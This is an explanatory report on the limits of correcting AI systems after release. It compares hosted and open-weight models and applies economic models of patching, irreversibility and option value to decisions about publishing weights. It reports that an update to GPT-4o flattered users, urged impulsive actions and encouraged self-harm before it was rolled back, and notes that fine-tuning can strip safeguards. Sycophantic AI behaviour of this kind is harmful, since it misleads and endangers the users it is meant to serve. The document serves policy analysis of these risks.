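# Irreversible harms and AI releases that cannot be patched: the limits of correction after deployment

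## What does it take to correct an AI system after release?

Correcting an AI system after release means changing, restricting or withdrawing it. Developers rely on being able to do this because testing finds only some of a system's faults, and many companies release products early, expecting to deal with the rest as users run into them. This works for many faults, but it fails when nobody can undo the harm, as with a death, or when the developer can no longer control the copies in use, as happens once anyone can download the model.

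### Weights, hosting and open release

A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a large file of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that the weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. Training sets the weights by running the model on many examples and adjusting the numbers. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model, and can also train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. NTIA gives the example of adding text from a language that the original training data lacked. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch, and it can also remove safeguards.

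Most people never hold the weights of the models they use. They type into a website or an app, or their software sends requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. A model used this way is called a hosted model because it runs on the provider's computers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that most of these releases leave out the training code and data, and that some carry restrictive licences.

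Bengio and colleagues order AI models by how much access outsiders have. The most closed are models that no outsider can use. Next come models that people can reach only through one application (Midjourney v7), then models that other software can use through an API (Claude 4), and then models that customers can also fine-tune through an API while the provider keeps the weights (GPT-5). More open still are models with downloadable weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1), and the most open are released with their weights, data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws a line at the public release of weights, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down.

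Some releases fall between models hosted by the developer and openly published weights. For example, some developers give weights only to approved researchers. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which proposes small safety add-ons, notes that many customers run models on their own premises or on mobile devices. In such cases the provider may know who has the copies, but others run them.

### The five steps of a correction

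Correcting an AI system after release takes five steps: the fault appears, someone notices it, someone makes a fix, the fix reaches every copy, and someone repairs the damage already done.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a correction that mostly worked. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and it finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

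**The fault has to appear.** It may do so only in circumstances that the tests didn't include. OpenAI's update did well in automated tests and with users in a small trial. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to AI incidents, gives further reasons why faults surface late. Some appear only when a model interacts with other systems or when an attacker tries something inventive, and some harms build up slowly. Other dangers arise only after release, as users find ways to get more out of a model, for instance by connecting it to other software. The system in use is then more capable than the one that was tested.

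Before a released model can be corrected, someone has to see how people use it and recognise a fault. A provider that hosts its model has records of this use but may have too many, and O'Brien and colleagues warn of alarms that go off constantly or not at all. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, still lists as open questions how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

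With open weights, no one holds the records. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggests indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models and altered versions that people post publicly, but concedes that these do not make up for the missing records. Open weights do have one advantage at this step, because many more people can examine the model. Bengio and colleagues think this makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely, though not guaranteed.

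**Someone makes a fix.** Here, a patch is any change after release that removes a fault or adds a safeguard. Patching a language model is awkward because there is usually no single faulty line to rewrite. *PatchBench* (2026) is a test set for one repair technique, activation patching, which changes a model's internal calculations as it runs. It tests whether a repair also works on close variants of the prompt that exposed the fault (paraphrases, new formatting, another language), and whether the model still responds as before to harmless prompts that look similar. People checked each of the 400 failures in the test set by hand to confirm that the specific model being repaired had produced it, because a request the model already refuses needs no repair.

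OpenAI avoided this difficulty in April 2025 by returning to a good earlier version instead of repairing the bad one. That approach cannot fix a fault that every version shares.

**The fix must reach every copy.** When the provider changes a hosted model, the change reaches all users. Where customers run the model themselves, someone has to deliver the change and the customer has to install it. Small files make delivery easier. The add-on in *Patching LLM Like Software* takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for a fairly small model, so it can be sent over a slow connection. For open weights, the developer can publish a corrected version and hope that users switch to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months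 later and that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI had no way of taking back gpt-oss-120b, as it could with GPT-4o.

Whether people who have a copy of a model adopt a fix depends a lot on who the fault harms. A company whose product gives wrong answers has a strong reason to install the better version. Someone who wants to use a dangerous ability does not see it as a fault and will keep the old copy.

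**Someone repairs the damage.** This last step lies largely outside the software. It requires finding the people who were harmed and offering them a suitable remedy, such as a refund, a retraction or a restored backup. O'Brien and colleagues place customer notice and remedy in the same stage as the return to normal service. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not undo the conversations that had already taken place, or what people did after them. With open weights, as Bengio and colleagues observe, it is also unclear who should be held responsible for a model that somebody else has modified.

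### What the provider can still do

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers that come with hosting a model and argue that a developer loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads. O'Brien and colleagues divide a similar list more finely, into restrictions by user, frequency, capability and type of use, with shutdown as the last resort. The table combines the two lists. In a few rows, the developer keeps a weaker substitute for the lost power.

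| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The provider sees requests and outputs and can investigate abuse | Lost, apart from indirect signs |
| Limit | The provider caps the number of requests, filters outputs or rules out risky uses | Lost; the holder can switch filters off |
| Block accounts | The provider bars particular users, or admits only approved ones | Lost; there is no account to block |
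| Update | All users get the new version | The developer can publish a new version, but the holder decides whether to use it |
| Roll back | The provider restores an earlier version for all users | Lost; the holder keeps the file |
| Withdraw | The provider switches the model off | The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies go on working |

O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models whose developer, or another party upstream of the user, controls access. They consider restrictions on other models largely unenforceable.

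Withdrawing a hosted model can also do harm. Few people depended on Microsoft's chatbot Tay when it was withdrawn after 16 hours, or on Meta's language model Galactica when it was withdrawn after three days. But switching off a model that sits inside other firms' software breaks that software, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that in certain industries this could lead to deaths. This is a large part of why they want the smaller measures, which might let a provider cut off the general public while keeping emergency services connected. Tse and colleagues note that customers can also override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through an API. However, the provider may detect this and can end the customer's access, which Toh and Jain consider the real difference that hosting makes.

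### Harm that no one can undo, copies that no one can reach

Irreversible harms and unrecallable releases block different steps of correction, though people describe both as irreversible, and either can occur without the other. Irreversible harm is damage that neither a later fix nor compensation can undo, so it prevents repair even when every earlier step has gone well. A release is unrecallable when the developer can no longer reach every copy, whether or not it meant to release the weights. The developer then can't deliver a fix to every copy, and it also has a harder time noticing problems.

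| | Someone can repair the harm | No one can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider can reach every copy** | A hosted chatbot takes on a wrong tone | A hosted model helps cause a death |
| **Provider cannot reach every copy** | Open weights carry a minor bias | Open weights carry weapons-relevant ability |

For most users, the GPT-4o update mainly changed the model's tone, but Casper and colleagues report that outside evaluators also found it encouraging self-harm. If a user had acted on such a reply on the Saturday, before the rollback, the rollback would have protected later users but would not have helped that user. The same fault can therefore belong in either of the upper cells, depending on who encounters it before it is fixed.

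A bias in open weights is a slower problem. Tse and colleagues describe how a small number of open models underlie a large share of applications, so one flaw turns up in many products at once. Each firm can correct its own product and can often review the decisions the flaw affected. But nobody can correct all the products, so the bias may persist for years where nobody checks for it.

Neither remedy is available when a model with weapons-relevant abilities is released as open weights. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, and the top models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Answering such questions well is still far from carrying out an attack. Bengio and colleagues also note OpenAI's report that versions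 it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. But OpenAI had to reach that judgement before it published the weights, because it could not have taken them back if it had found otherwise a month later.

### A one-way step, with degrees

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk. Z.AI's model GLM-5.3 is an example. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting such holes, it scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor. Z.AI put the weights online on 28 August. Until then, it could still have kept the model closed.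 A theft or leak of the weights is just as irreversible, even though the developer never decided to release them.

Some releases are harder to take back than others, depending on how many copies exist and how they spread. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Where most people get a model from one website, removing it from that site creates what Bengio and colleagues call a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

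A model's size also affects how easily its release can be corrected. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a model being available and people being able to use it. They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end graphics processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Most people who want to run a model that large will rent machines in a commercial data centre, which has an operator whom a court or a developer can contact. NTIA therefore regards size as a factor in how well a legal takedown request works. Such requests become less effective when someone makes a smaller version of the model. Solaiman and colleagues note that DeepSeek's reasoning model has distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate the large one, and that one of these runs on a personal computer.

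## How does the ability to patch change the care taken before release?

A developer that can fix its product cheaply after release has less reason to invest in pre-release care, meaning testing, safeguards and delay. Economists have studied this trade-off since the early 2000s, mostly for ordinary software. One of their main results is that customers can be better off with a faulty product now and a repair later than with a long wait. This result depends on conditions that AI models often fail to meet.

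### Why selling first and fixing later can make sense

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. If the firm waits, it can remove more bugs, but customers go without the product for longer. The results depend on the cost of repair. Writing a patch costs the same however many people use the program, and sending it to one more customer costs almost nothing.

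A hypothetical patch that costs $1 million to write works out to $100 per customer with 10,000 customers, but ten cents with 10 million. If a carmaker has to replace a faulty part at $100 per car, its bill rises from $1 million for 10,000 cars to $1 billion for 10 million. In the model, a larger market therefore leads a software firm to release earlier with more bugs, but has no effect on the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, a software firm without competitors also releases a buggier product than a maker of physical goods would, then invests more in support.

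A firm may not test more before release in a larger market, even though its bugs can hurt more people there. An earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), explains why. Investment in patching and early release reinforce each other: the better a firm is at patching, the earlier it can enter the market. In a large market each patch helps more customers, so the firm invests more in patching and releases earlier.

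In the model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because the price captures only part of the value of the extra months of use that an earlier release would give customers, so the firm gives those months too little weight.

The 2003 version also covers a market with two firms, in which the firm whose product is worth more to customers always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner, and the firm invests more in patching it. The number of bugs at release is therefore a poor measure of what customers get.

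Early release also brings in more people to look for faults. In *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, August and Niculescu (2013) modelled the rate at which bugs are found as depending on how many remain and who is looking. Before release, only the firm's testers look. Afterwards, the rate depends on the number of users and the share who send error reports, and with enough users it can exceed the testers' rate. Users also run into faults that testers cannot reproduce, because the cause lies in the user's own machine. August and Niculescu cite a 2002 memo in which Microsoft's chief executive said error reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in its Office XP programs with one update.

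In these models, more testing before release can still be worthwhile even when users find bugs this well. August and Niculescu found cases in which a firm should release later when its customers get better at reporting errors. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, studied bug bounties, the rewards that firms pay outsiders for reporting security holes. In their model, a firm with a bounty programme releases earlier. They expect this in practice only where a firm can check the reports and deploy fixes safely, and they regard bounties as an addition to strong in-house testing. They also summarise work by Jiang and colleagues (2012), which found that a firm that keeps testing after an early release can lower the number of failures over the product's lifetime, even though more bugs remain on the first day.

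### Where the argument fails for AI

In all these models, a bug is a temporary problem for a paying customer. This depends on four assumptions: the firm can fix the bug, the fix reaches the copies in use, the harm stops when the fix arrives, and the people harmed are customers whose displeasure costs the firm money.

AI developers can usually make some kind of fix, but it may not hold when users reword the prompt, so a firm that counts on one cheap repair may have to pay for several. The cost is still fixed in the economists' sense, since it does not depend on the number of users, but it is harder to predict.

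Hosted and open-weight models differ most in how patches are delivered. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) found that patches can benefit society as long as they are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop. Customers of a hosted model install nothing, so it meets the installation condition better than most ordinary software. Cheap installation is not enough for open-weight models, because some people who hold the weights will not want the fix.

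This also reverses the effect of market size. If many holders never install a patch, having more users leaves more copies with the fault and doesn't make the patch a better investment. The developer pays for testing only once, and it protects every copy, so a large expected audience is a reason to test more before publishing weights. Even the carmaker is in a better position, because it can recall its cars if it is willing to pay.

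A patch that spreads slowly can also help attackers. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, attackers can find a flaw by comparing the software before and after a patch. In the model, this method accounts for the largest share of attacks when patches reach users slowly, and it disappears when patches spread fast enough. Similarly, when open-weight developers announce a safer version, they reveal that the old one has a weakness, which anyone who kept the old version can still exploit.

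The assumption that harm stops once the problem is fixed can fail for hosted models too. August and Niculescu assume that bugs reduce a firm's goodwill at a rate that depends on how many bugs remain and how many people use the product. On this view, a bug reported early does little harm because few people have encountered it. This is a reasonable way to count crashes and lost working hours, but it does not suit deaths, because a death is a complete loss as soon as it happens and can befall the first user as easily as the millionth.

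Customers' complaints also put pressure on a firm only if the customers themselves are harmed. In August and Niculescu's model, users who lose time or suffer attacks think worse of the vendor, which gives it a reason to take care even without a regulator. But a fraudster who uses an AI model to write convincing messages has no reason to complain about it. The victim has no subscription to cancel and may never find out which model wrote the message.

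August and Niculescu also assume that customers stop imposing costs on the firm once it ends support, because most have moved on to newer products by then. Most users of an old open-weight model will probably move on too, but those who want it for a harmful ability that later models lack have a reason to keep using it, and they matter most for this kind of risk.

The economic case for early release applies fairly well to a hosted chatbot with an irritating tone, which meets nearly all the assumptions. The case is weakest for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because a fix does not reach the people who misuse the model, some of the harm is permanent, and most of the victims are third parties.

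### Does hosting make developers more careful?

A company that runs its own software has to deal with the failures itself, which might make it more careful than a company that hands the software over to its customers. In *Patching the Cloud*, Choudhary and Zhang (2015) modelled a vendor that provides software as a service, the ordinary-software counterpart of a hosted model, and a vendor that sells on-premises software, which customers run themselves. The hosted vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects.

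Even so, the hosted vendor's most profitable strategy is to release earlier and with more defects than the on-premises vendor does. It also fixes a smaller proportion of the defects and earns a larger profit. Easy repair can't be the whole explanation, since the hosted vendor both tests less and repairs less. This result is a reason not to assume that an AI provider will be careful simply because it pays for more of its own failures. Hosting changes several parts of the business at once, and the overall effect can be less care.

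Customers are not necessarily worse off when software has more defects. Choudhary and Zhang found that a hosted vendor may leave fewer defects after patching than is socially efficient, which means it may spend more on removing them than the improvement is worth. Such calculations normally count only the vendor's profit and the benefits to its customers. If defects also harm outsiders, the efficient number of defects is lower, and a vendor that seemed too careful may not be careful enough.

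*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) presents a model of AI releases that aims to explain why companies go quiet for a while, release a series of small changes, and occasionally replace something fundamental. Buhai calls the small changes patches, which include further training of an existing model and adjustments to its speed or price. A pivot is a larger change, such as a new base model, that costs more and is harder to reverse. In the model, the firm privately observes a measure of how its system is doing, which drifts and fluctuates over time. The firm patches when this measure falls to a lower limit and pivots when it rises to an upper one.

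Buhai's distinction is useful, but "reversible" here refers only to what it would cost to switch the firm's technology back or to another use, in particular if creditors took the firm over. The calculation includes the value to the firm and its buyers but not harm to other people. A release can therefore be expensive for the firm to reverse but easy to withdraw from users, or the other way around. A new hosted base model may be a costly pivot for the company, yet the company can withdraw it within a day. A slightly retrained open-weight model is a cheap patch by Buhai's standard, but the developer cannot get it back once people have downloaded it.

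Using the same model, Buhai suggests that regulators certify how well a firm can reverse its changes, for example by checking that it keeps earlier versions and introduces new ones gradually. A certificate would be useful only if it reflected actual tests, such as how long a rollback takes. Certification would help with hosted models, because a faster rollback limits the harm from a fault. Buhai also predicts that firms publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major change. If so, outsiders would have little recent information when it would be most useful. The paper proposes ways to test these predictions but does not estimate them from data.

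### The soft budget constraint

People who expect a rescue tend to make less effort beforehand. Economists call one version of this problem the soft budget constraint. János Kornai developed the idea to explain why state enterprises in socialist economies ignored losses that they knew the state would cover. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that the problem can arise even when the lender cares only about profit. In its model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two. Each period requires one unit of capital, and the bank cannot tell the projects apart at the start. Suppose that a poor project returns 1.5 units once finished. The bank would never knowingly spend two units on it, but after the first unit is gone, spending one more to get 1.5 back is better than stopping. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee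 this and apply for loans. They would stay away if the bank could convince them that it would refuse the second loan. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that splitting credit among small lenders can make such a refusal credible. The first lender must then share the gains with a second, so it monitors the project less closely, and the project ends up no longer worth rescuing. However, good projects that take a long time to pay off also struggle to get money.

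A patch works similarly to the second loan. Once a faulty model is in use, fixing it is better for almost everyone than leaving it alone, so nobody can credibly threaten to forbid the fix. The developer knows this when it decides how much to test. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer pays for its own patches. If it tests less because repair is cheaper, it may simply be saving money. It tests too little when other people bear the harm that occurs before the patch arrives.

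Being unable to patch a release gives a developer more reason to take care beforehand, but how much more depends on how much of the harm it bears, whether through liability or in some other way. Dewatripont and Maskin's model of refinancing suggests why. A refusal to refinance deters entrepreneurs with poor projects only if they lose from having a project stopped halfway. If they gain from starting it anyway, they apply regardless. A developer may likewise gain customers or attention by publishing weights while strangers suffer the consequences. Losing the ability to patch then makes the harm worse without giving the developer much more reason to prevent it.

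### How much care is worth buying?

A small calculation makes these effects easier to compare. Let x be the amount of care a developer takes before release, in units that cost k each. With no care, the released model has a serious fault with probability p₀. Each unit of care lowers the remaining probability by about 63 percent, so x units leave a probability of p₀·e^(−x), where e is roughly 2.718. If the fault is present, it causes harm worth h per month for T months. A developer that bears all the harm itself wants to make the following sum as small as possible:

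kx + p₀·e^(−x)·hT

The first part is the cost of care and the second is the expected harm. More care is worthwhile as long as it lowers the expected harm by more than it costs. The balance is reached when p₀·e^(−x)·hT equals k, and solving for x gives the best level of care:

x* = ln(p₀hT/k)

When p₀hT is smaller than k, the formula gives a negative number, and the best choice is to take no care at all.

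Suppose p₀ is 0.2, h is $10 million and k is $0.5 million. The developer of a hosted model fixes the fault after half a month, while people keep using published weights for 60 months. The table shows the best level of care for each model, first without and then with a one-time irreversible loss of $100 million if the fault is present. In the last two rows, there is no irreversible loss and the developer bears only a tenth of the original harm.

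| Case | Loss the developer counts if the fault is present | Care taken | Remaining probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | $5 million | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| Published weights | $600 million | 5.48 | 0.00083 |
| Hosted model, with irreversible loss | $105 million | 3.74 | 0.0048 |
| Published weights, with irreversible loss | $700 million | 5.63 | 0.00071 |
| Hosted model, developer bears a tenth | $0.5 million | 0 | 0.2 |
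| Published weights, developer bears a tenth | $60 million | 3.18 | 0.0083 |

In the first two rows, the harm from the weights lasts 120 times as long, but the developer takes only about eight times as much care because each unit of care removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The hosted developer spends about $0.35 million and accepts a one-in-ten chance of a fault, which is sensible if it can fix the fault in two weeks and nobody suffers lasting harm.

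The irreversible loss increases the care needed mainly for the hosted model, which now needs more than five times as much as before. The figure for the weights hardly changes, because the developer was already guarding against a loss of $600 million. A quick fix limits only harm that builds up over time, not a loss that occurs at once, so a provider that can switch its model off within hours still has good reason to test for faults that could kill someone.

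When the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, it takes no care with the hosted model, because it expects to lose $0.1 million from the fault and a single unit of care costs $0.5 million. With these numbers, the developer would have to bear more than half of the harm before any care was worth the cost. The developer of the weights still takes 3.18 units of care, so losing the ability to patch restores some effort.

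The developer of the weights takes more care than the hosted developer, but the expected harm to society is still larger. The remaining probability of a fault in the weights is ten times what it would be if the developer bore all the harm, and the expected harm to everyone rises from $0.5 million to $5 million. For the hosted model, the expected harm rises only from $0.5 million to $1 million.

These figures depend on simplifications, some of which make the hosted model look too safe. The calculation assumes that the provider notices the fault, makes a working fix and delivers it within half a month. If it took six months to notice a subtle fault, the best level of care would rise from 0.69 to about 3.26. The calculation also treats the repair time as constant, although a provider can influence it by investing in monitoring and patching, as the firms in Arora and colleagues' model do.

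For open weights, the formula may overstate what care can achieve. It assumes that a unit of care is equally effective for both models, although people who hold the weights can remove safeguards that the developer paid for. It also implies that enough testing can make the risk as small as the developer likes. If testing could not bring the probability of a fault in the weights below 1 percent, the expected harm would be at least $6 million however much the developer spent. The developer would then have to decide whether to publish the weights at all, and the formula does not include the option of withholding them.

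Other simplifications bias the result towards too much care. The calculation includes the cost of testing but not the loss to users who go without a useful product while the developer tests it. It also leaves out the faults that users would find and report after an early release. Harm from the weights may also fall well before 60 months as people switch to newer models, although it could rise if someone discovers a new way to misuse the old one.

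The developer in the example also decides once, using only what it knows at the time. A developer that expects to learn more about the risk has another reason to hold back a release it cannot reverse.

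## When should an irreversible release wait for more information?

An irreversible release should wait when waiting is likely to produce information that could change the decision, and when that information is worth more than the benefits people go without in the meantime. Economists developed this argument in the 1970s for decisions about wild land. It also applies to publishing model weights, but how much waiting helps depends on how developers learn that a model is dangerous.

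### The irreversibility argument

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland now or leave it standing. It knows what the farmland would earn but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of its plants. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government would average the forest's possible values and clear the land if the farmland was worth more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefits of such a project and justify restricting it. A government that waits can still clear the forest once it knows more, but if it clears the forest now, it can't reverse that decision when it learns what the forest was worth.

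Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result in the same year. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) summarise his result as showing that someone who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Participants' choices in their experiment strongly supported Henry's result.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment brought the same reasoning to a wide audience in business and finance. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 this year, and from next year they will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Building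 now gives up the option to wait, so Pindyck counts its value as part of the cost of investing. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because it would lose more revenue by waiting than it could save by knowing the price.

Irreversibility therefore doesn't rule a project out, but the prospect of new information raises the standard the project has to meet. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defended the original argument against critics in *Quasi-Option Value* and stressed that immediate development can still be the right choice.

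### A release in two periods

Suppose a model will be useful for two periods. Releasing it brings a benefit of 10 per period if it is safe and a net loss of 70 per period if it is dangerous. The developer thinks it is safe with probability 0.9 and counts everyone's gains and losses equally, whether they occur now or later. The expected net benefit of release is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70 = 2 per period.

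| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with the power to withdraw | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Release now, with no power to withdraw | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Run a hosted trial that reveals the truth, then decide about the weights | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Run a hosted trial that reveals the truth half the time | 2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

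A developer that waits and learns by the second period whether the model is safe will release it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Releasing the model irreversibly now is worth 4, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. Waiting is still better by 5, because it gives up an average benefit of 2 in the first period but avoids an average loss of 7 in the second. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it has only lost a period of use.

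Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of being able to act on later news. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting with news minus the value of waiting without it, which is 9 − 2 = 7 here. It equals the average loss from being stuck with a dangerous model in the second period, 0.1 × 70. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes it instead as a tax that would correct the decision of someone who ignores future news. A developer who ignores future news compares 4 for releasing with 2 for waiting, and releases. A tax of 7 would reduce the value of releasing to −3, so the developer would wait.

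Some authors use the term for a different quantity. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, takes the value of waiting and subtracts the best result available without waiting, which gives 9 − 4 = 5. The measure that Traeger attributes to Dixit and Pindyck also comes to 5 in this case. The news is worth 7 to a developer that has already decided to wait, while waiting remains worthwhile as long as the delay causes an extra loss of no more than 5.

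With these payoffs, an irreversible release has a positive average value if the probability of danger is below 12.5 percent. But if it will become clear within a period whether the release is dangerous, waiting is better at any probability above about 6.7 percent. Between those two figures, the release should wait even though its average value is positive.

Waiting is seldom certain to provide the missing information. If the truth emerges during the wait with probability r, waiting is worth 2 + 7r, and it beats immediate release only when r is above about 29 percent. A hosted trial is worth 4 + 7r, so in this example it is never worse than publishing the weights at once. The hosted figure assumes that people get the same benefits from the hosted version, which isn't true of those who need to run the model offline or keep their data on their own machines.

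The argument does not justify waiting forever, either. Suppose the developer runs a test that would detect a dangerous model half the time, and the test finds nothing. The probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. If two periods of use remain, the developer should now release the model, even if waiting one more period would show for certain whether it is dangerous.

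The developer in the example counts all the harm, so its loss of 70 is damage of 80 minus a benefit of 10. A developer that receives the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the damage still gains 2 per period from a dangerous model. It would release the model even if it knew the model was dangerous, so waiting to learn about the danger has no quasi-option value for it, though it may have commercial reasons to wait.

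### Gradual adoption when time brings the news

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) applied the irreversibility argument to AI across a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. People become more optimistic the longer they go without one, and they learn at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology.

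If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, so the left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The bracket contains what a stuck sector loses once the disaster arrives, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

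If every sector could switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. In the model, the only reason to wait longer is that a sector might be unable to switch back.

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer. When μ is high, only sectors with little to lose should switch. As μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, the condition holds for more sectors. In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent initial probability of disaster, which would strike after 20 years on average. Half the sectors would get stuck with the new technology, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the two technologies start out equally good. The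 table applies their formula to these numbers.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, growth of 2.6% | Sectors that should have adopted, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Faster growth in the new technology eventually slows its adoption, because faster growth makes a disaster worse, while a short delay gives up only a small part of the technology's very large long-run benefits. The term that multiplies the damage, 1/(ρ − g_N), rises from about 71 when the technology grows by 2.6 percent to 500 when it grows by 3.8 percent.

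These dates follow from the assumed 20-year wait for a disaster and are not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the true values are very uncertain, and they concede that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Adoption could also proceed much sooner if people learned about the dangers ten times as fast.

The model fits unrecallable releases better than irreversible harm. It assumes that a sector that can switch back after a disaster does so immediately and suffers no damage, so it leaves out deaths that a hosted AI system causes before its provider switches it off. Gradual adoption is also hard to arrange for published weights. A provider can limit a hosted system to low-risk industries at first, but every industry can use the weights once they are public. The model's main implication for publishing is that the date should be later when the damage would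 be greater and the learning slower.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they count only their own share of the damage. The economists suggest correcting this by setting higher taxes in sectors where adoption is likely to be hard to reverse, or by barring the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

### When only use brings the news

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that how fast people learn about AI's dangers depends on how widely they use it. In his 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the probability of noticing a harm equals the rate of adoption, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses the technology, and any harm becomes apparent if everyone does. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts it with lab learning, in which researchers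 can find the harm before anyone adopts the technology.

When adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to adopt quickly. In the two-period example, if use is the only way to find out whether a model is dangerous, releasing one that the developer can withdraw is worthwhile up to a 22 percent probability of danger. Between 12.5 and 22 percent, the release makes an expected loss in the first period, but what the developer learns improves the second period by more than that loss.

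Gans compares the best rate of adoption in the first period with what it would be if nobody could learn anything:

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

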